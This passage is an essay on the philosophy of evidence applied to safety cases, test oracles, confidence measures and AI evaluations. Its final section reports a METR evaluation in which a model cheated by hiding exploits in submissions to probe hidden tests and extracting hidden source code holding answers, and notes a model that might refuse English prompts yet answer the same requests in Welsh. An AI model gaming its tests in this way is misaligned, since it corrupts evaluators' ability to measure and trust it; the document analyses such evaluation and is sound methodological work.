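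Even so, the requirement is useful in practice because it gives a reviewer a reason to reject any test that would have had the same result whatever the system was like. The reviewer can ask whether a test has this flaw without first deciding whether the theory is true.

### Achinstein: evidence that nobody has to believe in

Hempel tried to remove background beliefs, and Glymour to put them to work. Peter Achinstein took a different course and distinguished several concepts of evidence, only some of which depend on what people believe. Achinstein (2003), in *The Book of Evidence*, introduces four. With the help of the summary in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Philosophy of Science Matters*, they can be put like this:

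- Subjective evidence is whatever a particular person takes to be evidence.
- Evidence relative to an epistemic situation is what someone with certain beliefs and powers of reasoning would be justified in taking as evidence. The NASA group uses this concept.
- Potential evidence gives a good reason to believe a claim whether or not anyone knows that it does, but the claim may still be false.
- Veridical evidence is potential evidence for a claim that is true, where an explanation also connects the claim with the evidence.

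In 1883, for example, Heinrich Hertz passed cathode rays between electrically charged plates and saw no bending, so he concluded that the rays carried no charge. In 1897 J. J. Thomson repeated the experiment with less gas left in the tube, and the rays bent. Given what physicists knew in 1883, Hertz had evidence for his conclusion. But he didn't have veridical evidence, whatever physicists believed at the time, because the rays are charged and the leftover gas had hidden the effect.

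Achinstein requires evidence to give a good reason for belief, and he puts a number on this. As Huang (2019), in *A Tool-Based View of Theories of Evidence*, explains, E is a good reason to believe H given B only if

P(H | E and B) > 1/2.

The definition of support used for safety cases so far is weaker, since it requires only that E raise the probability of H. Achinstein also insists that whether E is evidence for H must be a matter of empirical fact. Hempel's definition fails this requirement, because under it logic alone determines whether E confirms H.

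Some philosophers find Achinstein's conditions too strong. For example, if only 1% of children have measles, the first doctor's ratio of 30 raises the probability from 1% to about 23%. That is below a half, so Achinstein wouldn't count the spots as evidence of measles. Most doctors would, and they would keep the child away from other children until a blood test came back. Achinstein can reply that the spots are a good reason to do a blood test but not to believe that the child has measles. This distinction is fair, but safety reviewers need a word for findings that make a claim more probable yet leave its probability below a half, and "evidence" is the natural one.

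*The Book of Evidence* argues that scientists seek veridical evidence, and uses Thomson as an example. *Thinking about Achinstein* also questions whether the example shows that much. Scientists want their conclusions to be true, as Hertz did, but he needed a better pump to discover that his evidence wasn't veridical, and applying the definition more carefully would not have helped.

### Does this make anything evidence for anything?

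The obvious objection to Longino is that anyone can make any fact support any claim by adding a suitable assumption. If one assumes that full moons make bolts sound, then last night's full moon is evidence that the bolts in a wing are sound. Longino almost says this herself when she writes that anything that is the case can be taken as evidence for something. Levisohn (2001) quotes her own statement of the worry that knowledge might then be only an expression of people's desires or a tool of their interests.

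Longino argued in 1979 that unless assumptions can be established without evidence, nobody can draw a final line between what people take to be evidence and what is evidence. Showing that an assumption is false requires evidence, and that evidence depends on a further assumption. If someone doubts the further assumption, settling the doubt requires more evidence, which depends on another assumption. She therefore rejected the answer that the moon only seems to be evidence because full moons don't in fact affect bolts.

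This argument shows that nobody can settle the matter once and for all, but it doesn't show that the matter has no right answer. Hertz's tube had too much gas in it in 1883, even though nobody was in a position to know that then. Achinstein's concept of veridical evidence is meant for this kind of case.

The objection also mistakes where the freedom lies in Longino's account. People can choose different assumptions, but once the assumptions are written down, they determine what supports what. Longino says it would be irrational to judge evidence in a way that conflicts with one's own assumptions, so the believer in lucky spots is not entitled to conclude that her daughter has measles. The objection therefore amounts to a demand for some limit on which assumptions people can choose.

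### Longino's answer: expose the assumptions to criticism

In 1979 Longino proposed that being objective means more than reasoning consistently from one's assumptions. It also means stating them, so that other people can criticise them. In her 1990 book she developed this into the view that objectivity belongs to communities rather than to individuals. A person can't easily notice an assumption that seems too obvious to mention, but somebody who doesn't share it can. She set four conditions for a community whose criticism deserves trust:

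- There are recognised places to voice criticism, such as journals and conferences.
- The community takes up the criticism and responds to it, and doesn't merely put up with it.
- There are public standards that critics can appeal to and that people use to judge theories.
- Members have equal intellectual authority, so that arguments win on their merits and not because of who made them.

The dispute about hunting suggests what happens when these conditions only partly hold. Women who entered anthropology asked what women had been doing while the men hunted, which is the kind of question Longino would expect from newcomers. But IAI notes that their criticism often appeared in new feminist journals rather than the leading anthropological ones. So the critics had somewhere to publish, but the rest of the field was under less pressure to respond. In National Geographic's *prehistoric female hunter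 discovery upends gender role assumptions*, the archaeologist Geller says that researchers who found women with hunting tools usually said nothing about it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Science* quotes Kristen Intemann's similar argument that diversity helps because people with different experiences examine background assumptions more rigorously. This is plausible and fits the hunting dispute, but one dispute can't show how often it is true.

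Critics say that Longino mistakes well-run discussion for objectivity. Freedman (2009), in *Diversity and the Fate of Objectivity*, argues that Longino's objectivity comes down to agreement among people about standards that depend on their context. Freedman thinks this gives a good reason to want diverse scientific communities, but a political one. A community can meet all four of Longino's conditions and still agree on something false. Longino could answer that no method guarantees the truth, and that a false assumption is still more likely to come to light where people can attack it. That answer seems right, but it means that her conditions help people find errors, and agreement under them isn't a sign that none are left.

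Haack (1993) attacks a broader habit of arguing that, because the evidence doesn't decide between theories, people may choose the one that suits their politics. She thinks scientists in this position should suspend judgement until they have more evidence. This is good advice about chipped stones, because nobody urgently needs to know who used them. It is harder for a safety board to follow, because refusing to approve an aircraft until more evidence arrives is itself a decision with consequences.

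### How archaeologists test an assumption

Archaeology also suggests a limit on assumptions that doesn't depend on how well a community argues. *Feminism and Philosophy of Science* (Potter, 2006) describes a case that the philosopher Alison Wylie has studied. In the 1960s W. A. Longacre examined broken pottery from pueblos, which are villages in the American Southwest. He found that pottery from different groups of rooms had different painted designs, and took this as evidence that each group of rooms had housed an extended family organised around its women. He assumed that women learned small details of design from the relatives they worked beside, as later pueblo potters often did.

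Margaret Hardin then studied living Mexican potters and found that small details spread fastest and furthest, so a potter could have picked them up from a distant village, whereas potters who worked together shared the overall structure of a design. If prehistoric potters were similar, the small details Longacre studied were weak evidence about families, and archaeologists should have looked at the larger patterns.

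Hardin's study also assumed that modern Mexican potters are a good guide to prehistoric ones, so Longino is right that testing one assumption requires another. But Hardin's assumption doesn't depend on whether Longacre was right about families, and the potters she studied could have behaved as he expected. Although Longacre's theory shaped how he read the pottery, that reading could still be wrong.

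Wylie builds on cases like this to explain when archaeological evidence is trustworthy. As Potter presents the account, the background knowledge must be well established in the field it comes from, and the steps from the object to the past event should be few and leave little room for other causes. The assumptions must not depend on the hypothesis they help to test. When there are several lines of evidence, their assumptions must also be independent of one another, so that one mistake can't undermine them all. The assumption that full moons affect bolts fails the first condition, because no field that studies metal has established it. The argument from chipped stones to the hunting theory does poorly on independence from the hypothesis, because its assumption about who made tools comes from the theory the stones are supposed to support.

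Reviewers can decide where to look next by asking how likely each assumption would be to hold if the claim in the safety case were false, although this doesn't end the regress.

### Two reviewers and a silent instrument

Suppose a safety case claims that the bolts in an aircraft's wing have no dangerous cracks. The evidence is an ultrasonic inspection in which the instrument gave no warning for any bolt. One reviewer finds this convincing, but another doesn't, because she suspects that the sealant around the bolts absorbs the sound.

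Hempel's definition can't settle this, because it needs the report and the claim to share a vocabulary, and the report is about an instrument's signals while the claim is about cracks. The developer could rewrite the report as "none of the bolts has a dangerous crack", and it would then meet the definition. But the rewritten report would depend on the assumption that the two reviewers disagree about.

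Glymour would have them ask whether the instrument could have given a different result. If an engineer puts a bolt with a known crack under the same sealant and the instrument gives no warning, the inspection did not test the claim. If it does give a warning, the doubtful reviewer has lost her main objection, though both still rely on the same theory of how sound travels through metal.

On Achinstein's view, each reviewer may be justified by what he or she knows, but they can't both be right about whether the silence is a good reason to believe that the bolts are sound, because that depends on the sealant. Both reviewers could also reasonably accept the inspection even though the bolts are cracked. Their agreement would show that they had evidence in the sense of being justified by what they knew, but it would leave open whether the silence was in fact a good reason to believe that the bolts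 were sound.

It may also help to ask whether the reviewers have the same evidence. Evidentialism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, holds that people with exactly the same evidence are justified in believing exactly the same things. If that is right, and neither reviewer has made a mistake, one of them must know something that isn't in the file. Perhaps she once saw a cracked bolt pass an inspection like this one. She should say so, because the developer can't answer a doubt she keeps to herself.

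Longino would expect the reviewers to trace their disagreement to the sealant and to state the assumption openly so that others can criticize it. Her conditions also apply to the review itself. The doubtful reviewer needs a way to record her objection, and the developer has to answer it by a standard that both sides can see. The objection has to count for as much from the most junior person in the room as it would from the chief engineer. Wylie's conditions add that the answer should rest on evidence independent of the inspection. A hundred more readings showing no cracks through the same sealant would add almost nothing, but removing a few bolts and cutting them open would show directly whether the instrument had missed any cracks.

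## A software test report and the check behind it

A software test report may list no failures after thousands of tests. Each of those tests relied on a test oracle, the engineering term for whatever decides if the program's output is correct. The oracle may be a second program that computes the answer independently, a table of expected results, or a person comparing outputs with the requirements. If it accepts wrong outputs, a faulty program gets the same clean report as a good one.

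Bloomfield and Rushby use an oracle as the first worked example in their manifesto for Assurance 2.0. In the example, random tests support a claim about reliability, as they do in some nuclear safety cases. To rely on the tests, a reader has to accept that the oracle and the test procedure are sound, and that the software tested is the software people will use. A side-claim adds that nothing else could have spoiled the tests. As with Tim's driving, they want specialists to support that side-claim with a separate theory, here a theory of sound testing.

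### An oracle checked against the previous version

In the example, the evidence that the oracle is sound is that engineers validated it extensively against the previous version of the system. A critic can ask how the previous version is relevant to this one, which weakens evidence that otherwise looks fairly strong. Bloomfield and Rushby generalize this doubt by asking whether the evidence can discriminate between the claim and its negation, the "counterclaim".

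Bloomfield and Rushby suppose that the requirements have changed slightly since the oracle was validated. An oracle compares outputs with requirements, so the old validation doesn't show that the oracle is right for the new requirements. They conclude that the old validation has no value as evidence unless someone knows more about the oracle and the requirements.

That verdict is too harsh for the claim as stated. The claim has two parts: the oracle is right about the requirements that stayed the same, and it is right about those that changed. In this example, each part has an 80% chance of being true, independently of the other, so both are true with probability 64%. A good result on the previous version is certain if the oracle is right about the unchanged requirements, and has a 10% chance if it isn't. After a good result, the probability of the first part rises from 80% to about 98%,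 and the probability of both rises from 64% to 78%. So the validation does support the claim that the oracle is sound, but the probability of the second part is still 80%, and further validation against the previous version won't change it.

In their later report on confidence, Bloomfield and Rushby require the evidence to support every statement in a claim that joins several. For example, learning that a card is an ace supports the claim that it is the ace of hearts. That claim entails that the card is red, but learning that the card is an ace is no reason to think it is red. A reviewer who follows this rule will check the evidence for the changed requirements separately, and the old validation provides none.

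Philosophers call the critic's doubt an undercutting defeater because it is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, without showing that the claim is false. A rebutting defeater is evidence against the claim itself, such as a wrong output that the oracle accepted.

### Measuring the weight of evidence

The probability of the claim given the evidence, P(C | E), may be high only because people already believed the claim, as with the 99.2% after the careless afternoon of hacking tests.

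Bloomfield and Rushby therefore look for a measure of how much difference the evidence makes. They take several from confirmation theory, the part of philosophy that studies how evidence supports hypotheses, including these:

- Keynes (1921): log [P(C | E) / P(C)]
- Good, from codebreaking with Turing in the Second World War: log [P(E | C) / P(E | not-C)]
- Kemeny and Oppenheim (1952): [P(E | C) − P(E | not-C)] / [P(E | C) + P(E | not-C)]

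Each measure is positive when the evidence supports the claim, zero when it makes no difference, and negative when it counts against the claim. Good's measure is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure uses the two probabilities in that ratio but always lies between −1 and 1. In the hacking example, Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure is 0.9 for the diligent testers and a little under 0.09 for the careless ones.

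These last two measures always rank items of evidence in the same order, but Keynes's measure can give a different order. Suppose one item raises a claim's probability from 1% to 10%, and another raises a different claim's probability from 50% to 95%. Keynes's measure ranks the first item higher because it multiplied the probability by 10, while the second multiplied it by 1.9. Good's measure ranks the second item higher because its likelihood ratio is 19, compared with 11 for the first.

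This doesn't trouble Bloomfield and Rushby much, since safety reviewers want evidence that is strong on any of these measures. They also see some benefit in having several, because each requires assessors to make a different judgement. Good's measure requires a developer to estimate how likely a clean test report would be if the software were faulty, which an enthusiastic developer may never have considered. Bloomfield and Rushby would usually accept "low", "medium" or "high" as an answer. They recommend numbers mainly for "what if" experiments, and advise against making any one measure a rigid pass mark.

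By the same reasoning, repeating a kind of test soon stops helping. A second item of evidence adds most when it would be surprising given the first item alone, but expected if the claim is also true. After 10,000 passes, another pass is expected whether or not the claim is true, so it adds little. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest looking for a different kind of evidence, such as static analysis, in which engineers examine the code without running it. Static analysis also doesn't depend on the test oracle.

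They also want assessors to judge how well evidence supports the claim that matters, which may not be the claim that somebody measured. In their example from the Second World War, the US Army Air Force wanted to know where to armour its planes. Planes that returned from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and only 1.11 in the engines, which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. Abraham Wald realised that the figures left out the planes that hadn't returned. The survivors had fewer holes in their engines because planes hit there tended to crash. A test report can have a similar gap because it counts only the failures that the oracle recognised.

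### A clean report from a doubtful oracle

Let C be the claim that a program meets its requirements, and let E be the report that it passed every test. If C is true, the program is certain to pass. If C is false and the oracle is sound, the tests miss the fault with probability 0.05. For a reviewer who knows that the oracle is sound, the likelihood ratio is therefore 1 / 0.05, or 20.

Now suppose that the oracle may be broken in the worst way, so that it passes everything. Call the probability of this b, and assume for now that it is the same whether or not the program is faulty. A faulty program can get a clean report because the oracle is broken, or because the oracle is sound but the tests missed the fault:

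P(E | not-C) = b + (1 − b) × 0.05.

If b is 0.1, this comes to 0.145, and the likelihood ratio falls from 20 to about 6.9. If b is 0.5, it comes to 0.525, and the ratio is about 1.9. The last column of the table gives the confidence of a reviewer who started at even odds.

| Probability that the oracle is broken | Likelihood ratio | Highest ratio that more tests could reach | Confidence in the claim |
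|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | no limit | 95% |
| 0.01 | 16.8 | 100 | 94% |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 10 | 87% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2 | 66% |

The third column comes from replacing 0.05 with m, the probability that the tests miss a fault when the oracle is sound:

likelihood ratio = 1 / [b + (1 − b) × m].

More tests can reduce m but not b. Since (1 − b) × m is never negative, the denominator is at least b, so the ratio can't exceed 1 / b. If the oracle has a 10% chance of being broken, the ratio can't exceed 10 however many tests are run, and a reviewer who started at even odds could never be more than 91% confident.

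It is therefore often better to check the oracle before running more tests. With b at 0.1, cutting m from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the ratio from 6.9 to 9.2. Keeping the original tests and cutting b to 0.01 raises it to 16.8. Engineers can check an oracle by putting known faults into a copy of the program and seeing whether the oracle detects the wrong outputs.

Doubt about the oracle can also change the decision. If releasing a bad program would do four times as much harm as releasing a good one would do good, the board needs to be 80% confident that the program is good. Given the same test report, it should approve the program if b is 0.1 and refuse if b is 0.5. The board then has to decide whose estimate of b it can rely on, and the word of a team that wrote both the program and the oracle is weak evidence.

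The assumption of independence is doubtful too. Whoever writes the program and whoever writes the oracle usually work from the same specification, and if they misread it in the same way, the oracle will accept the program's mistake. The formula should use the probability that the oracle is broken given that the program is faulty. Suppose a reviewer gives even odds that the program is faulty and a 10% chance overall that the oracle is broken, but thinks the oracle is broken only if the program is faulty too. Then a faulty program has a 20% chance of having a broken oracle, and the likelihood ratio falls from 6.9 to about 4.2.

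### How good news can lower confidence

In these calculations a clean report always increases confidence at least a little, but Littlewood and Wright (2007) showed in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* that it can also reduce confidence. They modelled an imaginary expert assessing the claim that a safety system fails on fewer than one in a thousand demands (occasions when the system has to act). The expert isn't sure whether the specification or the oracle is correct, and the model pessimistically assumes that an incorrect oracle passes everything.

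In one example, an expert is 99.6% confident in the claim before testing. After the system passes 17,921 tests without a failure, her confidence falls to 66.8%.

Her initial beliefs explain the fall. If the specification is correct, she expects a system that fails about once in 2,500 demands, which easily satisfies the claim. But a system like that should have failed about seven times in 17,921 tests. If the specification is correct and the oracle is sound, she gives a record with no failures less than a 1% chance, but if the oracle is broken, such a record is certain. The clean record therefore raises her probability that the oracle is broken from 0.6% to 47%. Because she believes that the oracle and the specification tend to be wrong together, her probability that the specification is wrong also rises, from 0.4% to 33%. She expects a system built to a wrong specification to fail on about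 a third of demands.

This couldn't happen in the earlier calculation, because a program that satisfied the claim was certain to pass. Littlewood and Wright likewise prove that, in their model, failure-free testing never lowers confidence in the claim that a system is perfect. It can lower confidence in a claim that allows occasional failures, because a clean record may be better than we should expect even from a good system.

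A second example adds a formal verification that the system matches its specification. The expert starts 80% confident in the claim. Successful verification alone would raise her confidence to 96.6%, and 10,006 clean tests alone would raise it to 99.96%. With both, she ends up at 96.7%, so adding the verification to the tests lowers her confidence. She thinks that few systems are perfect and that imperfect ones almost never pass verification against a correct specification. In the model, any system passes verification against an incorrect one. A successful verification therefore raises her doubt about the specification, from 0.04% after the tests to 3.7%.

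Littlewood and Wright searched for parameters that would produce these results, and they admit that some of the values look unrealistic. They take no position on whether experts assessing real systems would ever be in this situation. Their pessimistic assumption probably also exaggerates the effect, since an oracle that misses only some failures is a poorer explanation for a long clean record. In another of their examples, tests and verification would each leave a doubt of 12% alone but only 4.5% together, and most people would expect two kinds of evidence to combine this way.

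How much two kinds of evidence help depends heavily on whether their assumptions fail together. Littlewood and Wright consider a system that has passed both verification and 4,602 tests, with a 20% prior chance that the specification is wrong. (Under simpler assumptions, with an oracle known to be perfect, that many tests without a failure would give 99% confidence.) If the oracle is sound whenever the specification is wrong, the remaining doubt is about 0.02%. If it is broken whenever the specification is wrong, the doubt is 9.8%, over 400 times as much, even though the test and verification results are the same. To judge how much the second kind of evidence adds, a reviewer should find out who wrote the oracle and what they worked from.

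### Should reviewers calculate confidence at all?

Littlewood and Wright saw their results as a warning against naively trusting the numbers that such models produce. Others have hoped to use numbers like these to accept or reject claims. As Nešić et al. (2021) describe the idea, a claim can count as true once the calculated belief in it exceeds a threshold chosen in advance.

Graydon and Holloway examined twelve proposed techniques for calculating confidence. To avoid misapplying the techniques, they altered the inventors' own worked examples where they could. They found counterexamples for nine techniques and had no suitable example to alter for the other three.

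One technique scores how sufficient the evidence is. With good evidence that engineers had dealt with 21 hazards, the overall safety claim scored 0.80. Graydon and Holloway then made the evidence about one hazard almost entirely inadequate, and the score fell only to 0.77, because the good evidence about the other hazards masked the problem. When they next merged 19 of the well-controlled hazards into one broad hazard, the score dropped to 0.08, although neither the system nor its evidence had changed.

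Another technique factored in analysts' confidence that they had found all the hazards. At 99.9% confidence, the system came out 90.0% likely to be safe. At 0.1% confidence, the figure was still 86.4%, which is not credible. A third technique used a checklist to rate the record of hazards. One of its questions was whether there was information on the competence of the staff, so two engineers with a long, documented record of incompetence could get full marks.

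Graydon and Holloway conclude that nobody has a good reason to use these techniques in deciding whether to deploy a critical system until strong evidence shows that the results are trustworthy. They don't claim that the underlying theories of probability are wrong. Proponents would need experiments with typical analysts and typical arguments to show that the techniques work in typical cases and fail only in odd ones. Graydon and Holloway also reject the defence that reviewers need some number and have nothing better, because a precise figure of unknown quality can inspire more trust than an honest opinion.

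Bloomfield and Rushby reply that these techniques probably fail because they use one number for two purposes. They overstate the finding when they write that all twelve techniques gave implausible results, but their explanation is plausible. In Assurance 2.0, reviewers first decide whether the argument is sound, and calculate confidence only if it is. This deals well with the masked hazard, because the inadequate evidence would miss its threshold and reviewers would find the argument unsound before calculating any confidence.

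It deals less well with the merged hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby offer two rules for combining confidence in the parts of an argument. The product rule multiplies the confidence figures. The more cautious "sum of doubts" rule adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 1. Suppose an assessor is 80% confident that a broad hazard is under control, then divides it into 19 narrower ones and gives each 80% as well. Under the product rule, her confidence falls from 80% to about 1.4%. A consistent assessor would give each narrow hazard almost 99%, but it would take an experiment to find out whether real assessors adjust their figures like this.

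A good estimate can lie above the results of both rules, although Bloomfield and Rushby expect any good estimate to lie between them. If four claims each have a 90% chance of being true, and are either all true or all false depending on whether the same oracle is correct, the chance that all four are true is 90%, while the product rule gives 66%.

Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that the absolute figures mean little. Combining four parts at 99% each gives 96%. If every part needs a similar argument, the figure falls to 85% at the next level, then to 52%, and then to 7%. Aircraft are evidently safer than such numbers suggest. They would use the figures to compare parts of an argument and find the weak ones, and leave the final decision to human judgement. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) likewise treats probability as only one of four perspectives on a case,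 alongside its logical soundness, its ability to withstand challenge, and the risks that remain.

Putting a number on confidence can still be useful in practice, because it can greatly reduce the testing required. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, early nuclear regulators in effect presumed that a protection system was faulty, and typically asked for enough random testing to show that it would fail on fewer than one in a thousand demands. If they had accepted 90% confidence that the system had no dangerous faults, testing would only have needed to show that a faulty system fails on fewer than one in a hundred demands, because 0.1 × 0.01 is one in a thousand. However, this reduction depends on the 90%, which is the kind of figure that Graydon and Holloway distrust.

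### Two recent proposals

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* brought the dispute to AI in 2025 by applying both of Bloomfield and Rushby's rules to a fragment of an argument that an AI model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The fragment had only seven parts, but each needed 99.3% confidence for the whole to reach 95%. According to the paper, such figures will probably be very hard to justify, especially for claims about the future, but several diverse arguments for the same claim might help. Littlewood and Wright's results suggest that the benefit depends on whether the arguments share assumptions.

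To make the estimates less subjective, the paper adapts the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts make estimates and revise them over several rounds. Language models replace the experts, so outsiders can repeat the process. This helps them find out how a developer arrived at a figure, but it doesn't make the figure right. Graydon and Holloway had already pointed out that a technique that always reports medium confidence would be perfectly repeatable. Language models trained on much the same text may also make the same mistakes.

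The 2025 paper explains confidence by comparing a safety case with a weather forecast. If it was sunny on 19 of the 20 days when a forecaster predicted sun, she can say she is 95% confident in her next prediction of sun. AI safety cases have no such record. Graydon and Holloway proposed that researchers compile one for safety arguments in general and check whether systems with higher calculated confidence have fewer accidents, though they recognised that accidents are rare and most safety arguments are confidential. Without such a record, the paper seems about right to conclude that credible numbers are very hard to get, but that trying to produce them can improve the safety case.

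In 2026, *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* proposed replacing the single probability with three numbers that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. In its usual setting, r favourable and s unfavourable observations give a belief of r / (r + s + 2) and an uncertainty of 2 / (r + s + 2). Nine passes and nine failures give 0.45 for belief, 0.45 for disbelief and 0.1 for uncertainty. With no tests, the uncertainty is 1. A single probability might be 50% in both cases, which would hide the difference between conflicting evidence and no evidence.

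The paper illustrates its method with a simple example, which is the kind of support that Graydon and Holloway found too weak. The counting formula also does not include the oracle, so 18 passes give a belief of 0.9 and 198 give 0.99 even if the oracle would have passed anything. An author has to add the oracle separately as an assumption, in one of two ways. She can keep the claim conditional all the way up the argument, as "the program meets its requirements, provided that the oracle is sound", or she can average over the possibility that the oracle is broken and mark the assumption as used, so that nobody counts the same doubt twice.

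In the earlier calculation, the first way gives a likelihood ratio of 20 with a condition, and the second gives 6.9 without one. A board needs the second ratio to check whether its confidence meets its threshold. But if it sees only the resulting 87% confidence, it can't tell that an afternoon spent checking the oracle might be more useful than another thousand tests.

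## Test results of language models that change meaning with the assumptions

Testers of language models also need an oracle, and it may have to decide whether the model cheated as well as whether its answer is correct. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and caught it cheating more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup (METR, 2026). The result was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating.

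### Three figures from one set of runs

These figures estimate the model's "50% time horizon". As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains, this is the time people would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing, not how long the model itself can run. METR gives a model tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to its successes and failures. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

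METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests used to grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

| What METR does with cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
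|---|---|---|
| Counts them as failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 16 hours. It solves two honestly, cheats on five and fails three. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 40% if the tester discards those five attempts. If the model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, 16 hours is within that horizon only when cheating counts as success.

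Each way of scoring the attempts in which the model cheated relies on an assumption about what it would have done without the shortcut. Counting them as failures assumes that the model couldn't have solved those tasks honestly, but it may have taken the shortcut on tasks it could have solved. Counting them as successes assumes that finding the answer shows as much ability as doing the work. Copying an answer out of hidden source code takes some skill, but not the skill of writing several days' worth of software. Discarding them assumes that the model was no more likely to cheat on tasks it couldn't do than on tasks it could. If it cheated mostly on the hard ones, the results on the remaining tasks overstate its ability.

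The confidence intervals don't cover this uncertainty. The interval around 11.3 hours ends at 40 hours, far below the figure that METR gets by counting the same attempts as successes. Each interval shows how uncertain the estimate is once somebody has chosen how to count those attempts.

METR considers none of the three figures robust. The highest is far outside the range that METR believes its tasks can measure reliably, and discarding the cheating attempts leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Even the lowest depends on METR having caught the cheating, since an undetected cheat counts as a success. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

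How to count cheating depends partly on the claim. A company that wants to know whether the model can do a programmer's job should probably count cheating as failure. But in a safety case which argues that a model is too weak to be dangerous, a developer who quoted only the lowest figure, 11.3 hours, would be resolving the uncertainty in its own favor. The cheating may even be evidence against such a claim, because a model that gets at files its testers tried to hide has shown some of the skill that a red line for hacking is meant to cover.

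METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It relied instead on other test scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This is reasonable, but the conclusion now depends on trusting the developer's scores and assuming that this model did not break the trend, which is one of the things evaluators run tests to check. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but it warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

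### What a clean safety test can show

Many safety tests have a simpler design. *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Longjohn, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how evaluators often give the model a fixed set of prompts and mark each output as harmful or not harmful. Suppose every output is harmless.

How much this supports the claim that the model is safe depends on what an unsafe model would be like. Compare a perfectly safe model with one that fails once in 1,000 trials on average, each trial being independent of the others. The safe model is certain to get a clean result. The unsafe one gets through n trials without a failure with probability 0.999ⁿ, so the likelihood ratio is

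1 / 0.999ⁿ.

A reviewer who started at even odds reaches 73% confidence after 1,000 clean trials, when the ratio is about 2.7, and 95% after 3,000, when it is about 20.

If the unsafe model instead fails once in a million trials, 3,000 clean trials give a ratio of 1.003. Her confidence rises from 50% to less than 50.1%, and she would need about three million clean trials to reach 95%. The imaginary safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched was stricter still, allowing a one in ten million chance of catastrophe per year. If people had a billion conversations with the model each year, and any of them could lead to catastrophe, the chance per conversation would have to be around one in ten million billion.

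Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out what this means for tests that developers could afford. Kaur defines the "evidential ceiling" of a test as the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds within a fixed budget. The comparison is not with a perfectly safe model. Kaur compares a harm rate p with half that rate, because safety reports most commonly claim a 50% reduction. For n clean trials, the ratio in favour of the lower rate is

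[(1 − p/2) / (1 − p)]ⁿ.

When p is small, this comparison takes about twice as many trials as the comparison with a perfect model. The table applies the formula to 520 trials (the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests) and to 100,000 trials (which Kaur takes as the most anyone could feasibly run).

| Higher harm rate (p) | Ratio after 520 clean trials | Ratio after 100,000 clean trials |
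|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 14 | over a billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.3 | over a billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.03 | about 150 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.003 | 1.6 |
| 1 in a million | 1.0003 | 1.05 |

With 100,000 trials, a clean result can double the odds only if p is above about 1 in 72,000. Nobody has good figures for the worst harms, such as help with biological weapons, so Kaur doesn't claim that they are rarer than that. Where a harm might be that rare, Kaur wants developers to rely on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger tests. That seems right, although this limit comes only from the test budget, so more trials would raise it, unlike the limit that a doubtful oracle imposes.

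The calculation also assumes that the trials are roughly independent, which they often aren't. Test authors tend to write many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one of them will probably refuse the rest. If the 520 prompts come in families of 25 with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family, a standard rough correction reduces them to the equivalent of about 153 independent prompts. The 14 in the first row of the table then falls to about 2.2.

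Another assumption is that the scoring rule stays fixed. A stricter grader who also marks borderline outputs as harmful will count more failures, and more frequent failures are easier to test for. But the claim then covers borderline outputs as well as dangerous ones.

Kaur finds that a clean test can be stronger evidence than a single harmful output. At a harm rate of 1 in 100 and 520 prompts, Kaur calculates that the clean test carries 1.4 times as much evidence. A model with a harm rate of 1% should produce about five harmful outputs in 520 trials, and a model with half that rate between two and three, so a single harmful output also favours the lower rate, by a factor of nearly 7. Because both results support the lower rate, the clean result doesn't outweigh the failure. If the claim were that the model never produces harmful outputs, a single harmful output would refute it.

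### When attackers fail

Developers also hire red teams, people who attack a model and adapt their approach as they go. Kaur extends the formula to these attacks by comparing how often they would succeed against a dangerous model and against an acceptable one. If a campaign succeeds 90% of the time against dangerous models and 10% of the time against acceptable ones, a single failed campaign gives a ratio of 0.9 / 0.1, or 9, in favour of the model being acceptable. A fixed test with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 would need about 4,400 prompts to give the same ratio.

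If the attackers succeed against 85% of acceptable models, however, one failed campaign gives a ratio of only 1.5, and five give less than 8. A report that listed only the attackers' success rate against dangerous models would not reveal this problem. Kaur also warns against counting every message in a campaign as a trial. If an expert sends 100 messages, each based on the reply to the last, they count together as one trial.

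To estimate the 90% figure, testers need a model they already know to be dangerous. This model is a positive control, like the bolt with a known crack. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their attacks succeed against these models.

### Do the prompts represent use?

Even if a model passes every prompt in a very long test, the result is not evidence of how it handles requests unlike those in the test. For example, a model could refuse every prompt in an English-only test but answer the same requests in Welsh, and adding more English prompts would not reveal this.

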